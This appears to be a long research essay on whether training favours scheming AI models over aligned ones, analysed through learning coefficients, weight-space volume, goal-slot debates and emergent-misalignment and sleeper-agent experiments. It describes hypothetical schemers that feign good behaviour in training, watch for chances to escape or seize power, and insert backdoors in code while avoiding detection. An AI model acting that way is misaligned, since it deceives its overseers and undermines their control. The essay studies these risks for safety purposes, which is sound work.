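Some of the models' behavior looks more purposeful. The models trained on insecure code were more willing to deceive and did worse on a test of ethical conduct in text-based games, but playing a malicious character would also produce deception and unethical choices. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave only when the user's message contained a certain trigger word, but this doesn't require any reasoning about when it is safe to misbehave.

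Betley and colleagues discuss work that found evidence for this explanation inside the models. It identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity that grows stronger when a model is trained on insecure code and then appears in answers unrelated to code. If the pretrained model already represents such characters, fine-tuning may only have to select one. The update would then be small because it only has to point to a character, much as in Carlsmith's picture of pointing to a concept.

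A language model's goals may just be the goals of the character it plays. If so, changing the character changes the goal, and the short updates are direct evidence that goals are easy to change. This seems plausible for a model that mostly imitates people, but less so for one that has had long reinforcement learning on hard tasks, because that training may have shaped its planning around one objective. Replacing that objective could then require changes elsewhere to keep the model equally capable.

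Emergently misaligned models also differ from the schemer in the simplicity argument, which behaves well in training. They misbehave openly, and they presumably have a higher loss than the original model on the data that taught it to be helpful. The odds between the original and misaligned models therefore depend on this difference in loss as well as on Δλ.

A closer test would start with two models that behave the same way in training but pursue different long-term outcomes when circumstances allow. Researchers could look for the shortest update that turns one into the other without loss of capability. The length of that update would limit how much the models' description lengths can differ. They could also disturb both models' weights in the same ways and compare how much the losses rise, which would give some evidence about the volume of low-loss weights around each model.

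## Arguments that goal structure spreads through the network

Carlsmith's 50-parameter pointer depends on the assumption that a model stores its goal separately from the skills that serve it. Some researchers doubt that trained networks work this way. If a goal consists of habits and tastes spread across the network, billions of weights might help encode it. The k/2 limit on what k goal weights can add to the learning coefficient, λ, would then be too loose to be useful.

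### The dispute over goal slots

The critics reject a picture in which a model has a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine made up of its world model, its means-end reasoning and its other skills. In this picture, changing the goal in the slot redirects the engine without changing the engine itself. Carlsmith thinks that comparisons between schemers and other models generally assume something like this, and he calls it a very open question how well real networks fit the description.

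Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot. They call the view that an inner goal explains an AI's behaviour "goal realism". Their own view, goal reductionism, is that a network learns many habits, each triggered by certain situations, and that people may find it convenient to describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

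Belrose and Pope argue partly from efficiency. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that an engine able to serve any goal has to keep information irrelevant to its current goal and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Networks trained as a whole for one task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable modules, so Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect a separate slot for the goal by default.

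They also argue that finding an explicit objective inside a system may not reveal what the system pursues. In their example, a hospital's planning software asks a language model for many plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the software picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect that the software, given enough plans, will pick one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The behaviour depends on both the language model and the classifier, so the classifier's weights alone don't determine the goal.

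Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain a lot of human behaviour. For example, he might buy a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, with both the goal and how the flight serves it in mind. An AI that reasons like this has a goal in a fairly strong sense. He agreed that if models have goals only in a weak, descriptive sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. Belrose has since described the section on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who aren't persuaded by the essay's main objection to counting arguments. Belrose added that the essay wasn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

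Hubinger's reply is about how to count. If random bits fill the tape from which a computer reads its program, a short program that ignores the rest of the tape comes up more often than a long one, because the remaining bits can take any values. A later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay applies this to goals. "The goal is", followed by whatever bits happen to be in memory, is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness". Belrose objected that neural networks are nothing like this theoretical computer. Hubinger agreed that such reasoning is hard to apply to real systems, but thought it even riskier to apply it without the mathematics.

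The comment's example only works if there is a slot in which almost any content gives a working agent. The unspecified bits correspond to weights that the training loss doesn't constrain. If a goal consists of thousands of habits, filling in the weights at random would probably produce a network that can't do its tasks, rather than one with a strange goal.

A slot might develop anyway, because a general planner can replace many separate habits. Another commenter argued that training favours general-purpose search and solutions that generalise for the same reason: both reduce what the network has to store. Suppose that each task needs 10,000 weights if handled by habit, while a planner needs 10 million weights plus 100 for each task. The planner then needs fewer weights in total once there are more than about 1,010 tasks. So Millidge's argument is weaker for frontier models, which train on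 a very wide range of tasks, than for networks with a narrow range.

Reductionism also leaves the coefficient difference, Δλ, well defined. Belrose and Pope accept that an agent's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation, so one can still compare networks that behave alike in training but differently when they get a chance to seize power. But if a network has no separate slot for its goal, it is harder to justify assuming that two such networks differ only in their goals.

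### Messy goals

Carlsmith partly agrees with the critics. He calls a model "cleanly goal-directed" if its goal is distinct from the engine that pursues it. In a "messily goal-directed" model, goals emerge from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. He regards this as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also act on impulse, such as taking a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar.

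Habits can work better than reasoning when time is short and the environment is familiar. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who thinks through every trade, even if those rules would fail in another market. So Carlsmith expects models around or somewhat above human level to remain messy to some extent.

If he is right, training might not be able to turn an aligned model into a schemer with a tiny adjustment, and might have to change habits, tastes and patterns of attention throughout the model. This is a significant concession, because the estimate of 50 parameters covers a pointer, which also needs a mechanism that will follow it.

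Messiness could also make schemers worse at their tasks. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to donate the wages to animal charities, and the other enjoys the work. He expects the second to do the job better, because the animal lover's compassion would get in the way. He makes a similar argument about two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves bricks and the other for a payment at the end, but he considers it speculative and gives it little weight.

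The volume argument applies only if the two models have equal losses, so a schemer whose values interfere even slightly with its work may lose the comparison regardless of the volumes.

Schemers may also need cleaner goals than other models do. An assistant that values helping people for its own sake could earn much of its reward through well-trained habits. But a schemer behaves well because it judges that doing so leads to power, and it has to be ready to stop when that changes, so its good habits can't be completely hard-coded, as Carlsmith notes.

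The two models could then differ in how they are organised as well as in their goals. Hubinger's sum, in which they share a world model and an optimisation procedure, would no longer describe them. It isn't obvious which would have the lower λ. In the example of the planner and the habits, this depends on the number of tasks.

### The cost of a schemer's extra reasoning

Even with a clean goal slot, a schemer has to work out things that other models don't, and Carlsmith describes several of these tasks. A schemer has to conclude from its long-term goal that it should do well in training, and it has to keep checking whether it is time to escape or take over. It may also try to undermine its overseers before then, for example by putting backdoors in the code it writes, and it then has to avoid getting caught.

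Carlsmith thinks a schemer may find it easy to decide to do well in training, but that checking for opportunities could take a lot of thought. He compares the schemer to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state, where the police set traps and control much of what the planner sees. If the schemer waits too long, people may solve alignment first. If it spends too much effort on checking, its work suffers and training may correct it.

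Writers on deceptive alignment usually treat this reasoning as slowing the model down and the goal as making it more complex. Carlsmith isn't sure they are right to separate the two, because the extra reasoning may have to be encoded in the weights, or may need machinery of its own, and would then add to complexity as well.

He makes a rough comparison using a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer needs ten steps to decide to do well in training, it uses about 0.1% of the steps that could have gone towards earning reward. He estimates that a concept like honesty takes a million parameters, so a simpler goal would save at most about 0.0001% of the network's parameters. The first percentage is about a thousand times the second, although one is a share of compute and the other a share of parameters. He adds that the calculation may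 not apply to models that can reason in parallel with their other work or remember an earlier decision.

One can also try to compare the schemer's reasoning with the 50-parameter pointer by counting weights. In this example, ten steps take up one layer, and one layer of a trillion-parameter model has a billion weights. The reasoning would share that layer with many other computations, but if it needed just one in 100,000 of the weights for itself, it would use 10,000, or 200 times as many as the pointer.

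The calculation of the goal's share of the learning coefficient should include only weights that an aligned model could do without. Any capable planner can reason from ends to means, so an aligned model may already have most of what it would need to decide to do well in training.

A schemer could also store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. Carlsmith observes that the stored conclusion might take up as much space as a goal. Training might even keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

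The machinery that checks for opportunities may add less to the learning coefficient λ than its size suggests. In training, its output should normally be "wait", so a broken version that always outputs "wait" would do equally well on the training data. The training loss therefore penalises false alarms and wasted effort, but it may leave many of the weights that would recognise a real opportunity free to vary. These weights would add little to λ, even if they make the model much more dangerous.

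Carlsmith concludes that the burden of extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit a schemer gets from a simpler goal. He also thinks both effects could be small compared with other factors, such as when training stops or how much room the model has to write out its thoughts.

Hubinger's team gave models a hidden backdoor and trained them to reason deceptively. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones, which Hubinger takes as strong evidence that training won't remove such reasoning just because it is unnecessary. Another researcher objected that the team had trained the deceptive behaviour directly, whereas a schemer would arrive at it from a goal of its own. The experiment is therefore some evidence that deceptive reasoning can persist, but it doesn't show whether training would produce a schemer or an aligned model.

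### Extra machinery as a constraint on the weights

Pope argues that a schemer's extra machinery directly reduces its volume. In a reply to Carlsmith's report, he breaks the schemer's thinking into four steps: having some goal, working out that doing well in training serves it, working out how to do well, and doing it. A model that directly tries to do the task needs only the last two.

Pope illustrates this with an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws what the user asked for. One could argue that most image generators draw a llama first, because there are many possible llamas and only one way to draw none. Pope answers that a network needs working circuits to draw any llama. Far more settings of the weights leave the early layers doing nothing in particular, so llama-drawing networks are rare.

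The volume law lets us compare the two effects. Suppose that 2^50 different goals could lead to scheming, and that each has a separate low-loss region of the same size. Together they have 2^50 times the volume of one region, an advantage of about 35 nats in log volume. Suppose also that the extra machinery constrains M weights quadratically, which adds M/2 to λ. With a million training samples, each such weight reduces the log volume by about 6.9 nats. Six of them reduce it by about 41 nats, which is more than the advantage from all 2^50 goals, if we ignore the constants in the volume law.

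This calculation is unfavourable to schemers because it treats every goal as a separate region with the same λ. If the training loss leaves a schemer's goal weights free, the regions join and λ itself is lower. Freeing k weights lowers λ by k/2, so the comparison is then between the number of weights the schemer's goal leaves free and the number its machinery constrains.

Hubinger thinks Pope's breakdown leaves out what models other than the schemer need. In Hubinger's version, an aligned model has to work out how to be aligned, and a model whose goal is simply to score well needs a hard-coded specification of what scoring well means, which a schemer can derive instead. Hubinger agrees with Pope that the circuits for reasoning constrain the weights. But storing an answer also takes weights, and doesn't always take fewer than computing it.

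As with the pointer, this helps the schemer only if the other models can't derive the same thing. If they can, Pope's argument is hard to answer.

Pope also expects networks to prefer short chains of reasoning to long ones. In a network of 100 layers, two circuits of 50 layers can run side by side, and each could start at any of 51 positions, which gives 2,601 arrangements, while a single chain of 100 layers has only one. The difference is about 11 bits, but it comes from the number of regions rather than from λ, so it doesn't grow with the amount of training data.

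### A shared direction and a distributed solution

Experiments on emergent misalignment also give some evidence about how widely a trait spreads through a network. Drake and Eberstadt compared low-rank updates with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B, using the same 6,000 insecure coding tasks. They counted an answer to an unrelated question as misaligned if an AI judge rated it both coherent and misaligned.

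In the instruction-tuned model, a rank-32 update led to misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The difference persisted across training runs from four random seeds. It also appeared in the base model, where the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. Training on secure code produced almost no misaligned answers with either method.

Drake and Eberstadt then measured how closely the changes from fine-tuning followed a persona direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones. In the table, 1 means that a change points exactly along this direction, 0 that it is unrelated, and −1 that it points the opposite way.

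| Update | Misaligned answers | Agreement with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The 5.1% figure comes from a single run, while the 3.4% figure pools several runs. Still, misalignment fell as the update gained more trainable parameters, and the models got better at writing insecure code.

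To test whether the direction causes misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size. They also removed the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%. Removing a random direction made hardly any difference.

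Their explanation is that the pretrained model already represents a misaligned character. A low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses this character, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill without it. In support, they found that moving the original model's activations towards the character lowered its loss on insecure code. But it also lowered the loss on secure code by roughly 70% as much, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to insecure code.

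Fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave a different result. The fully fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time. When Drake and Eberstadt replaced the weight changes with low-rank approximations, misalignment returned gradually as they raised the rank. They conclude that the trait was part of a distributed solution, and suggest that data closer to broad misalignment can lead a model directly to it, even when the model has spare capacity.

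Drake and Eberstadt also tried to prevent misalignment by steering a seven-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction while it trained on the medical data. The misalignment rate instead rose from about 24% to about 50%, with increases in all three random seeds. Steering in random directions left the rate at or below its original level. They think that training strengthened the persona to compensate for the steering.

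This shows that the medical solution uses the direction, but it is weaker evidence that the solution is distributed, because training could compensate in the same way even if the whole trait lay along one direction. The evidence from low-rank approximations bears more directly on spread, but it comes from a single run.

Drake and Eberstadt contrast this outcome with an experiment on insecure code, in which they removed the persona direction during low-rank training and got less misalignment. They conclude that removing the direction helps when the persona is a shortcut and can backfire when it is part of a distributed solution. But the experiments differed in more than their training data. In the insecure-code experiment, they projected the direction out of a 32-billion-parameter model during a low-rank update. In the other, they subtracted a fixed amount of it from a smaller model during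 full fine-tuning. Any of these differences might explain why the results differed.

The findings may not generalise well either. They come from the Qwen2.5 family, and the effect of rank didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Drake and Eberstadt cite other work in which full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. Several of their own results come from single runs, and many of the rates are close to zero, where errors by the judge matter more. The transplant result leaves out a fourth seed because its model gave too few misaligned answers to define a direction.

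### How much of the network a trait involves

A persona direction is small compared with the network. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it consists of 5,120 numbers, or about one for every six million weights. If these numbers were extra weights, they could add at most 2,560 to λ.

Drake and Eberstadt describe work by Casademunt and colleagues, who reduced misalignment by removing a few selected directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning. Misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code fell roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The researchers tested the models with the directions left in, so training had settled on different weights.

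Such results put an upper bound on how many numbers are needed to influence a trait, but they don't show how many weights produce it. A persona direction works only because many later weights respond to it, and an aligned model may use most of those same weights when it writes a villain's dialogue.

The directions also differ between datasets. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions for insecure code, medical advice, financial advice and extreme sports, after correcting for patterns common to all the model's activations. Agreement was 0.27 between code and medical advice, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs. Agreement between separate runs on insecure code was 0.75 to 0.84. A model may therefore have several ways of being broadly misaligned that overlap only a little.

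The low-rank approximations of the medical update give a much larger figure than the directions do. Drake and Eberstadt tested approximations up to rank 256, and misalignment came close to its full rate within that range. A rank-256 change to a square matrix with 5,120 rows takes about a tenth as many numbers as the matrix itself, and a tenth of the model would be 3.2 billion numbers. This is a very loose upper estimate of how many numbers the trait takes, since the update also contains the medical advice and whatever else the model learned from the data.

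### Why spread is different from a difference in λ

Suppose the critics are right that a goal affects every weight in the network. The aligned model and the schemer might then differ in every weight. Let the aligned model's loss be the sum of (wᵢ − aᵢ)² over all d weights, and let the schemer's be the sum of (wᵢ − bᵢ)², where aᵢ ≠ bᵢ for every i. Every weight holds goal content, so each goal accounts for all of its model's λ. But both losses are quadratic in all d weights, so both coefficients are d/2 and Δλ is zero.

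Making one valley steeper than the other wouldn't change this, because steepness affects only the constant c in the volume law. By contrast, in the earlier example where a goal weight switches on a module of M weights, the goal content is a single weight and Δλ is M/2.

So the spread of a goal raises the number of weights involved, but it changes Δλ only if the two goals constrain those weights differently. In the simplest case, where the loss constrains each weight quadratically or not at all, let s be the number of weights that it constrains only in the aligned model and t the number that it constrains only in the schemer. Then

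Δλ = (s − t)/2

Each argument about schemers describes something that adds to s or t. Weights add to s if the aligned model's goal constrains them and the schemer's goal doesn't. A specification that an aligned model has to store but a schemer can derive also adds to s. The circuits for the schemer's extra reasoning add to t if training requires them to work. Weights that both models constrain cancel out, whether or not they hold goal content.

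If a goal involves only 50 weights, s and t can't be more than 50. If it involves 3.2 billion weights, they could be enormous. If 1% of those weights count towards s and none towards t, Δλ is 16 million, which overwhelmingly favours the schemer. If that 1% counts towards t instead, Δλ is minus 16 million.

The two groups could also largely cancel. If each of the 3.2 billion weights independently has a 1% chance of belonging to s and a 1% chance of belonging to t, Δλ will typically be around 4,000 in either direction. Weights that form a circuit would probably become free together, which makes larger differences more likely. With circuits of 10,000 weights each, Δλ would typically be about 400,000 in either direction.

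Belrose and Pope's argument therefore removes a reason to expect Δλ to be small, but gives no reason to expect it to favour schemers. Pope's argument about extra machinery and Carlsmith's about extra reasoning suggest that Δλ might favour aligned models, but neither includes a measured value for s or t.

Drake and Eberstadt's experiments don't measure them either, though one result shows what to look for. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, shifting the model's activations either way along the persona direction changed the training loss by at most 0.01, so the loss on that data barely depended on the trait. With a million samples, however, the relevant tolerance is about one millionth, so a rise much smaller than 0.01 could still count towards λ.

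## Whether a small share makes the volume difference negligible

Fifty parameters can be a tiny part of a large model and still change the volume of its low-loss region by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

### From fifty parameters to a volume ratio

Carlsmith estimated that pointing at an aligned goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at a schemer's. Suppose that the loss constrains those 50 weights quadratically and independently in the aligned model, and leaves them free in the schemer. Each one adds 1/2 to the aligned model's learning coefficient, so Δλ is 25. If the two models have equal losses on n = 10^13 training tokens, the odds in favour of the schemer are about

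n^Δλ = (10^13)^25 = 10^325

The natural logarithm of this ratio is 25 × ln(10^13), or about 748 nats.

In a trillion-parameter model whose λ is at its ceiling of 500 billion, 25 is a share of 5×10^-11. In a million-parameter model, also at its ceiling, the share would be a million times larger, but the odds would still be 10^325, because at either size, whatever the two models being compared have in common cancels out.

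Fifty goal weights can produce a Δλ of at most 25 if the loss constrains the rest of the network equally under both goals. If the schemer needs a pointer of its own and the loss constrains it just as tightly, Δλ is zero and the odds are even. Also, n includes only the training samples that bear on the goal. With a million of these and a Δλ of 25, the ratio falls to 10^150.

### Fifty bits instead of fifty constrained weights

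Carlsmith got 50 parameters by allowing one for each of the pointer's 50 bits. Using the bits directly gives a very different volume ratio. Each bit halves the volume, so 50 bits reduce it by a factor of 2^50, which is about 10^15, or 35 nats.

The two ratios differ because they are based on different levels of precision for each weight. When the loss rises quadratically, a Bayesian learner with n samples confines a weight to within roughly 1/√n of its best value. For 10^13 samples that is about one part in three million, and specifying a number that precisely takes 21.6 bits, or 15 nats. This is the (1/2) ln n term for each constrained weight. Fifty such weights take 1,080 bits, compared with only 50 bits at Carlsmith's rate.

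Suppose only a weight's sign matters, so that the loss is the same for every positive value and much higher for every negative one. This rules out half the volume, so specifying the weight requires one bit, but the remaining half doesn't shrink as the tolerance ε falls. The weight therefore adds nothing to λ, and its one bit is part of the constant c in the volume law. Fifty such weights require 50 bits, however much training data there is.

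Real pointers may be somewhere in between. A rough pointer could be enough to pick out the right concept, but the loss might still rise slightly as the pointer moves away from its best setting, and even a slight rise counts in full toward the strict λ.

For a Bayesian learner, either ratio would make a schemer practically certain if nothing favoured the aligned model. The difference between the ratios matters if scheming requires extra machinery. If each extra weight that the loss constrains reduces the schemer's advantage by 15 nats, three such weights are enough to cancel an advantage of 35 nats, but cancelling an advantage of 748 nats takes 50 weights.

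### How much the number of goals adds

If N goals have separate regions of equal volume, the log of their total volume is ln N nats greater than the log volume of one region. The 35 nats for 2^50 scheming goals came from this formula. If the regions differ in volume, the total is at most N times the largest, so the log of the total exceeds the log volume of the largest region by at most ln N nats.

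Adding 748 nats in this way would take 10^325 goals. The model in Carlsmith's example has only about 10^15, or 2^50, concepts, though it could combine them. For example, there are 2^100 ordered pairs of concepts, but pointing to a pair takes twice as many bits as pointing to one concept. If each bit halves the volume, the longer pointer makes each region 2^50 times smaller, which cancels the increase in the number of goals. If the longer pointer instead takes another 50 constrained weights, the log volume of each region falls by another 748 nats, while the increase in the number of goals adds back only 35. In that case, complicated goals add almost nothing to the total.

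Aligned goals count too. If there were 1,000 of them, the schemers' advantage from numbers would fall from 35 nats to 28.

If training leaves the schemer's goal weights free, the regions join, and a Δλ of 25 already includes every goal that those 50 weights can encode. Adding ln N would then count the same volume twice.

### Small compared with a loss gap

The table converts several differences into nats and odds, assuming 10^13 tokens. The last column divides the nats by the number of tokens, which gives the increase in loss per token that would cancel the schemer's advantage.

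| What favours the schemer | Δλ | Nats | Odds | Loss gap that cancels it, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fewer constrained weight | 0.5 | 15 | 3 million to 1 | 1.5×10^-12 |
| A pointer shorter by 50 bits | 0 | 35 | 10^15 to 1 | 3.5×10^-12 |
| 2^50 goals instead of one, with equal volumes | 0 | 35 | 10^15 to 1 | 3.5×10^-12 |
| 50 fewer constrained weights | 25 | 748 | 10^325 to 1 | 7.5×10^-11 |
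| 10,000 fewer constrained weights | 5,000 | 150,000 | 10^65,000 to 1 | 1.5×10^-8 |

A schemer would reach a loss gap of 7.5×10^-11 if, on one token in a billion, it gave the correct token a probability 7% lower than the aligned model did. Such a gap is too small to detect directly. If the two models' losses on a single token typically differ by 0.001 nats in either direction, bringing the statistical error down to the size of the gap would take about 18 times the training data.

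So 748 nats is negligible next to almost any measurable difference in performance, and a schemer's extra reasoning could easily reduce its performance by enough to outweigh those 748 nats. But this is true whatever the goal's share of λ. If the two models compute the same outputs on all the training data, the performance gap is exactly zero and the 748-nat difference remains.

### Small compared with measurement errors and constants

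Subtracting one model's estimated λ from another's wouldn't reveal a Δλ of 25. If both coefficients are near 500 billion, each estimate would have to be accurate to better than one part in 20 billion.

Current estimates are nowhere near that accurate. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) reports an estimate of 32 for a language model with a million weights and 39 for one with 33 million. The ceilings for these models are 500,000 and 16.5 million. A difference of 25 is more than half of either estimate but at most 0.005% of either ceiling.

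Direct estimates of volume have the same difficulty. Scherlis and Belrose find that the logarithms of individual samples span a range comparable to the number of weights. They regard an overestimate of 100 orders of magnitude as imperceptible. For Pythia 31M, 325 orders of magnitude would be less than a millionth of the logarithm they report. An error this large hides the difference without reducing it.

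The constants in the volume law, by contrast, can make a real difference in volume that outweighs the effect of Δλ. If the aligned model's low-loss region is wider than the schemer's by one part in a billion in each of a trillion directions, its volume is larger by a factor of e^1000, which is more than enough to cancel 748 nats. The effect of Δλ must eventually dominate as n grows, but that could take an impossible amount of data. If the constants gave the aligned model an advantage of a million nats, a Δλ of 25 would outweigh it only once n exceeded about 10^17,000.

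The constants could just as easily favour the schemer. They cancel if the two models are identical apart from their pointers, but they might not if a goal affects the rest of the network even slightly.

At a fixed tolerance, the ratio of volumes can also depend on the total λ, through the constants. Suppose the loss is a sum of squares, with every weight between −1 and 1. The constrained weights share the allowance ε, so the more of them there are, the closer each has to be to its best value. An extra constraint therefore removes a larger fraction of the volume in a larger network. Freeing 50 weights multiplies the volume by about (λ/ε)^25, ignoring a factor of a few hundred. If λ is 500 billion and ε is 0.01, this is about 10^342, and ε^-25 contributes a factor of only 10^50.

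In this example, a smaller goal share goes with a larger ratio of volumes. The Bayesian odds don't depend on the total in this way, because the probability of the data here is a product with one factor for each weight.

### Evidence that training resembles random sampling

All these odds apply to a Bayesian learner. Real training starts at one random point and follows the slope of the loss downward. The slope is usually estimated on small batches of data, in which case the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Real training might be insensitive to volume ratios of this size, or to volume altogether.

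*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that training responds to volume. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a million networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, stopping each as soon as it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded how each network labelled 100 new images and treated each pattern of labels as a different function. For comparison, they drew a million functions from an approximation of the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution of randomly drawn networks that fit the training data.

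About 10^30 functions fit the training images, but the same few dozen accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, datasets and training algorithms.

This is relevant to goals because the functions agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, as an aligned model and a schemer would. But a function needs a probability of at least about one in a million to show up in a million runs, so the experiment compares functions whose probabilities differ by at most a factor of about a million, or 14 nats. At 10^13 tokens, a single constrained weight accounts for a slightly larger difference. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that the pattern continues for rarer functions.

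Their data also suggest that training produces rare functions more often than a Bayesian learner would. About 2.3% of the trained networks computed functions that didn't appear in any of the million Bayesian draws. If the same were true of goals, training might still realistically produce a type of model with very little volume. The Bayesian probabilities come from a theory of infinitely wide networks, though, which may be less accurate for real ones.

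### Tests of the volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well because, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. Recent tests have given conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples. These networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. A later study by Yang and colleagues used much more data and estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics. In many of its examples, typical low-loss networks generalised as well as trained ones or better.

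Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so measuring a volume meant counting combinations of weights. They used a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time, with a correction that made it visit rare levels of accuracy as often as common ones. From this they estimated how many of the networks that fitted the training images perfectly had each level of accuracy on new images.

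With 30 training images, networks trained by gradient descent on the full dataset were 21 to 30 percentage points more accurate than typical random solutions. With 600 images, the gap was 5 to 14 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more, and the training method less, as the training set grows.

However, the trend is not entirely steady: with small-batch training, the gap widened between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases. The number of solutions also falls rapidly on either side of the most common accuracy. So even at 600 images, training reached networks that a random draw would almost never find, which is direct evidence that training can override a large difference in volume.

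It is unclear whether the gap would close at the scale of a frontier model, because that means extrapolating from 600 images to 10^13 tokens. Pakman and colleagues also caution that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

### The time it takes to reach the larger region

Even if training favours larger regions, it may take a long time to find them. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later, often abruptly, starts to generalise. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime. The memorising and generalising solutions both have almost zero training loss, so λ should help determine which one a Bayesian learner prefers.

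Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved, while training accuracy barely changed. One would expect this if training was moving to a region with more volume. But the networks first spent a long time in the memorising region. According to Cullen and colleagues, λ ranks the regions, while training dynamics determine when a network moves between them.

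The fall in estimated λ is better evidence here than the exact formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive. For this network, the formulas put λ between about 2,800 and 27,000 for the memorising solution and at about 81,000 for a generic generalising one, the opposite order from the estimates. These figures aren't comparable, because the memorising formula treats one layer of the network as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may be less complex than the generic formula assumes. Some of the fall in estimated λ might have come from the weight decay used in training, which pulls weights towards zero.

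Random noise lets a network leave one region for another. Gradient descent with a suitable kind of added noise samples from the Bayesian posterior if it runs for long enough. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of the two limits, infinite training time and zero noise, can matter. If training runs forever and the noise then shrinks to zero, the result is the posterior in its low-noise limit. If the noise vanishes first, the network can stay in whatever minimum it reaches, however little volume surrounds it.

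Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe the later stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material in which some regions are hard to reach. Under certain assumptions, they show that SGD settles locally into a tempered Bayesian posterior, which gives the data more or less weight than usual depending on how freely SGD can move in that region.

To test this, they trained many copies of a small network on a toy dataset and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD chose one cluster more often than approximate Bayesian sampling did, but after they corrected for tempering, the two distributions almost matched. They chose the correction's length scale by checking which values fitted the SGD results, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Their theory also assumes that training reaches an approximate steady state, and it doesn't fully cover Adam and similar algorithms.

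Tempering alone would do little to the odds between two goals. If it reduced the weight of every training sample by a factor of 1,000, the effective n would fall from 10^13 to 10^10, and a Δλ of 25 would still give odds of 10^250. Inaccessibility is more serious, because the size of the schemer's region is irrelevant if training can't reach it in the time available.

### Volume between basins

Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. One reason is that the noisy training this requires would take unrealistically long. Another is that SGD has the wrong distribution even within a single basin, or valley of the loss. Without noise, the weights converge much faster along steep directions than shallow ones. SGD's noise is stronger in the steep directions, whereas Bayesian sampling requires equal noise in all directions.

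They find a weaker claim more realistic, that volume matters between basins but not within them. For two low-loss regions A and B, they divide the log odds into two parts:

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln [V(A)/V(B)] + ln [f(A)/f(B)]

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and V is the region's volume under the distribution of initial weights. The remaining factor, f, is the average amount by which training has raised or lowered the probability density there. At the start of training, f is 1 everywhere, so P equals V. Scherlis and Belrose propose that, for suitable regions, the volume term is still larger than the f term at the end of training.

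If A is the schemer's region and the volume term is 748 nats, training would have to favour the aligned region by more than 748 nats per unit of volume to reverse the odds. This could easily happen. If every training run passed close to the aligned region first and then stayed there, the density term would be as large as necessary, whatever the volumes were.

The claim about basins also gives no prediction for two models in the same basin. A path of low-loss settings could conceivably connect an aligned model to a schemer that differs from it in only 50 weights. How much their relative volumes matter would then depend on how training spreads within the basin, which is where Scherlis and Belrose expect the Bayesian picture to fail.

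The training algorithm may matter too. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive algorithms such as Adam partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume, which might explain why these algorithms often generalise worse than plain SGD. If so, a difference in volume between two goals should affect training less with adaptive algorithms than with SGD.

### What follows under each assumption

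The effect of a 50-weight difference depends more on how training works than on the size of the goal share.

| Assumption about training | Effect of a 50-weight difference |
|---|---|
| It samples the Bayesian posterior, and the losses are equal | Favours the schemer by up to 10^325 to 1 |
| The same, but each weight costs only one bit | Favours the schemer by about 10^15 to 1 |
| It samples the Bayesian posterior, and the schemer's loss is higher by more than 7.5×10^-11 nats per token | Too small to stop the odds from favouring the aligned model |
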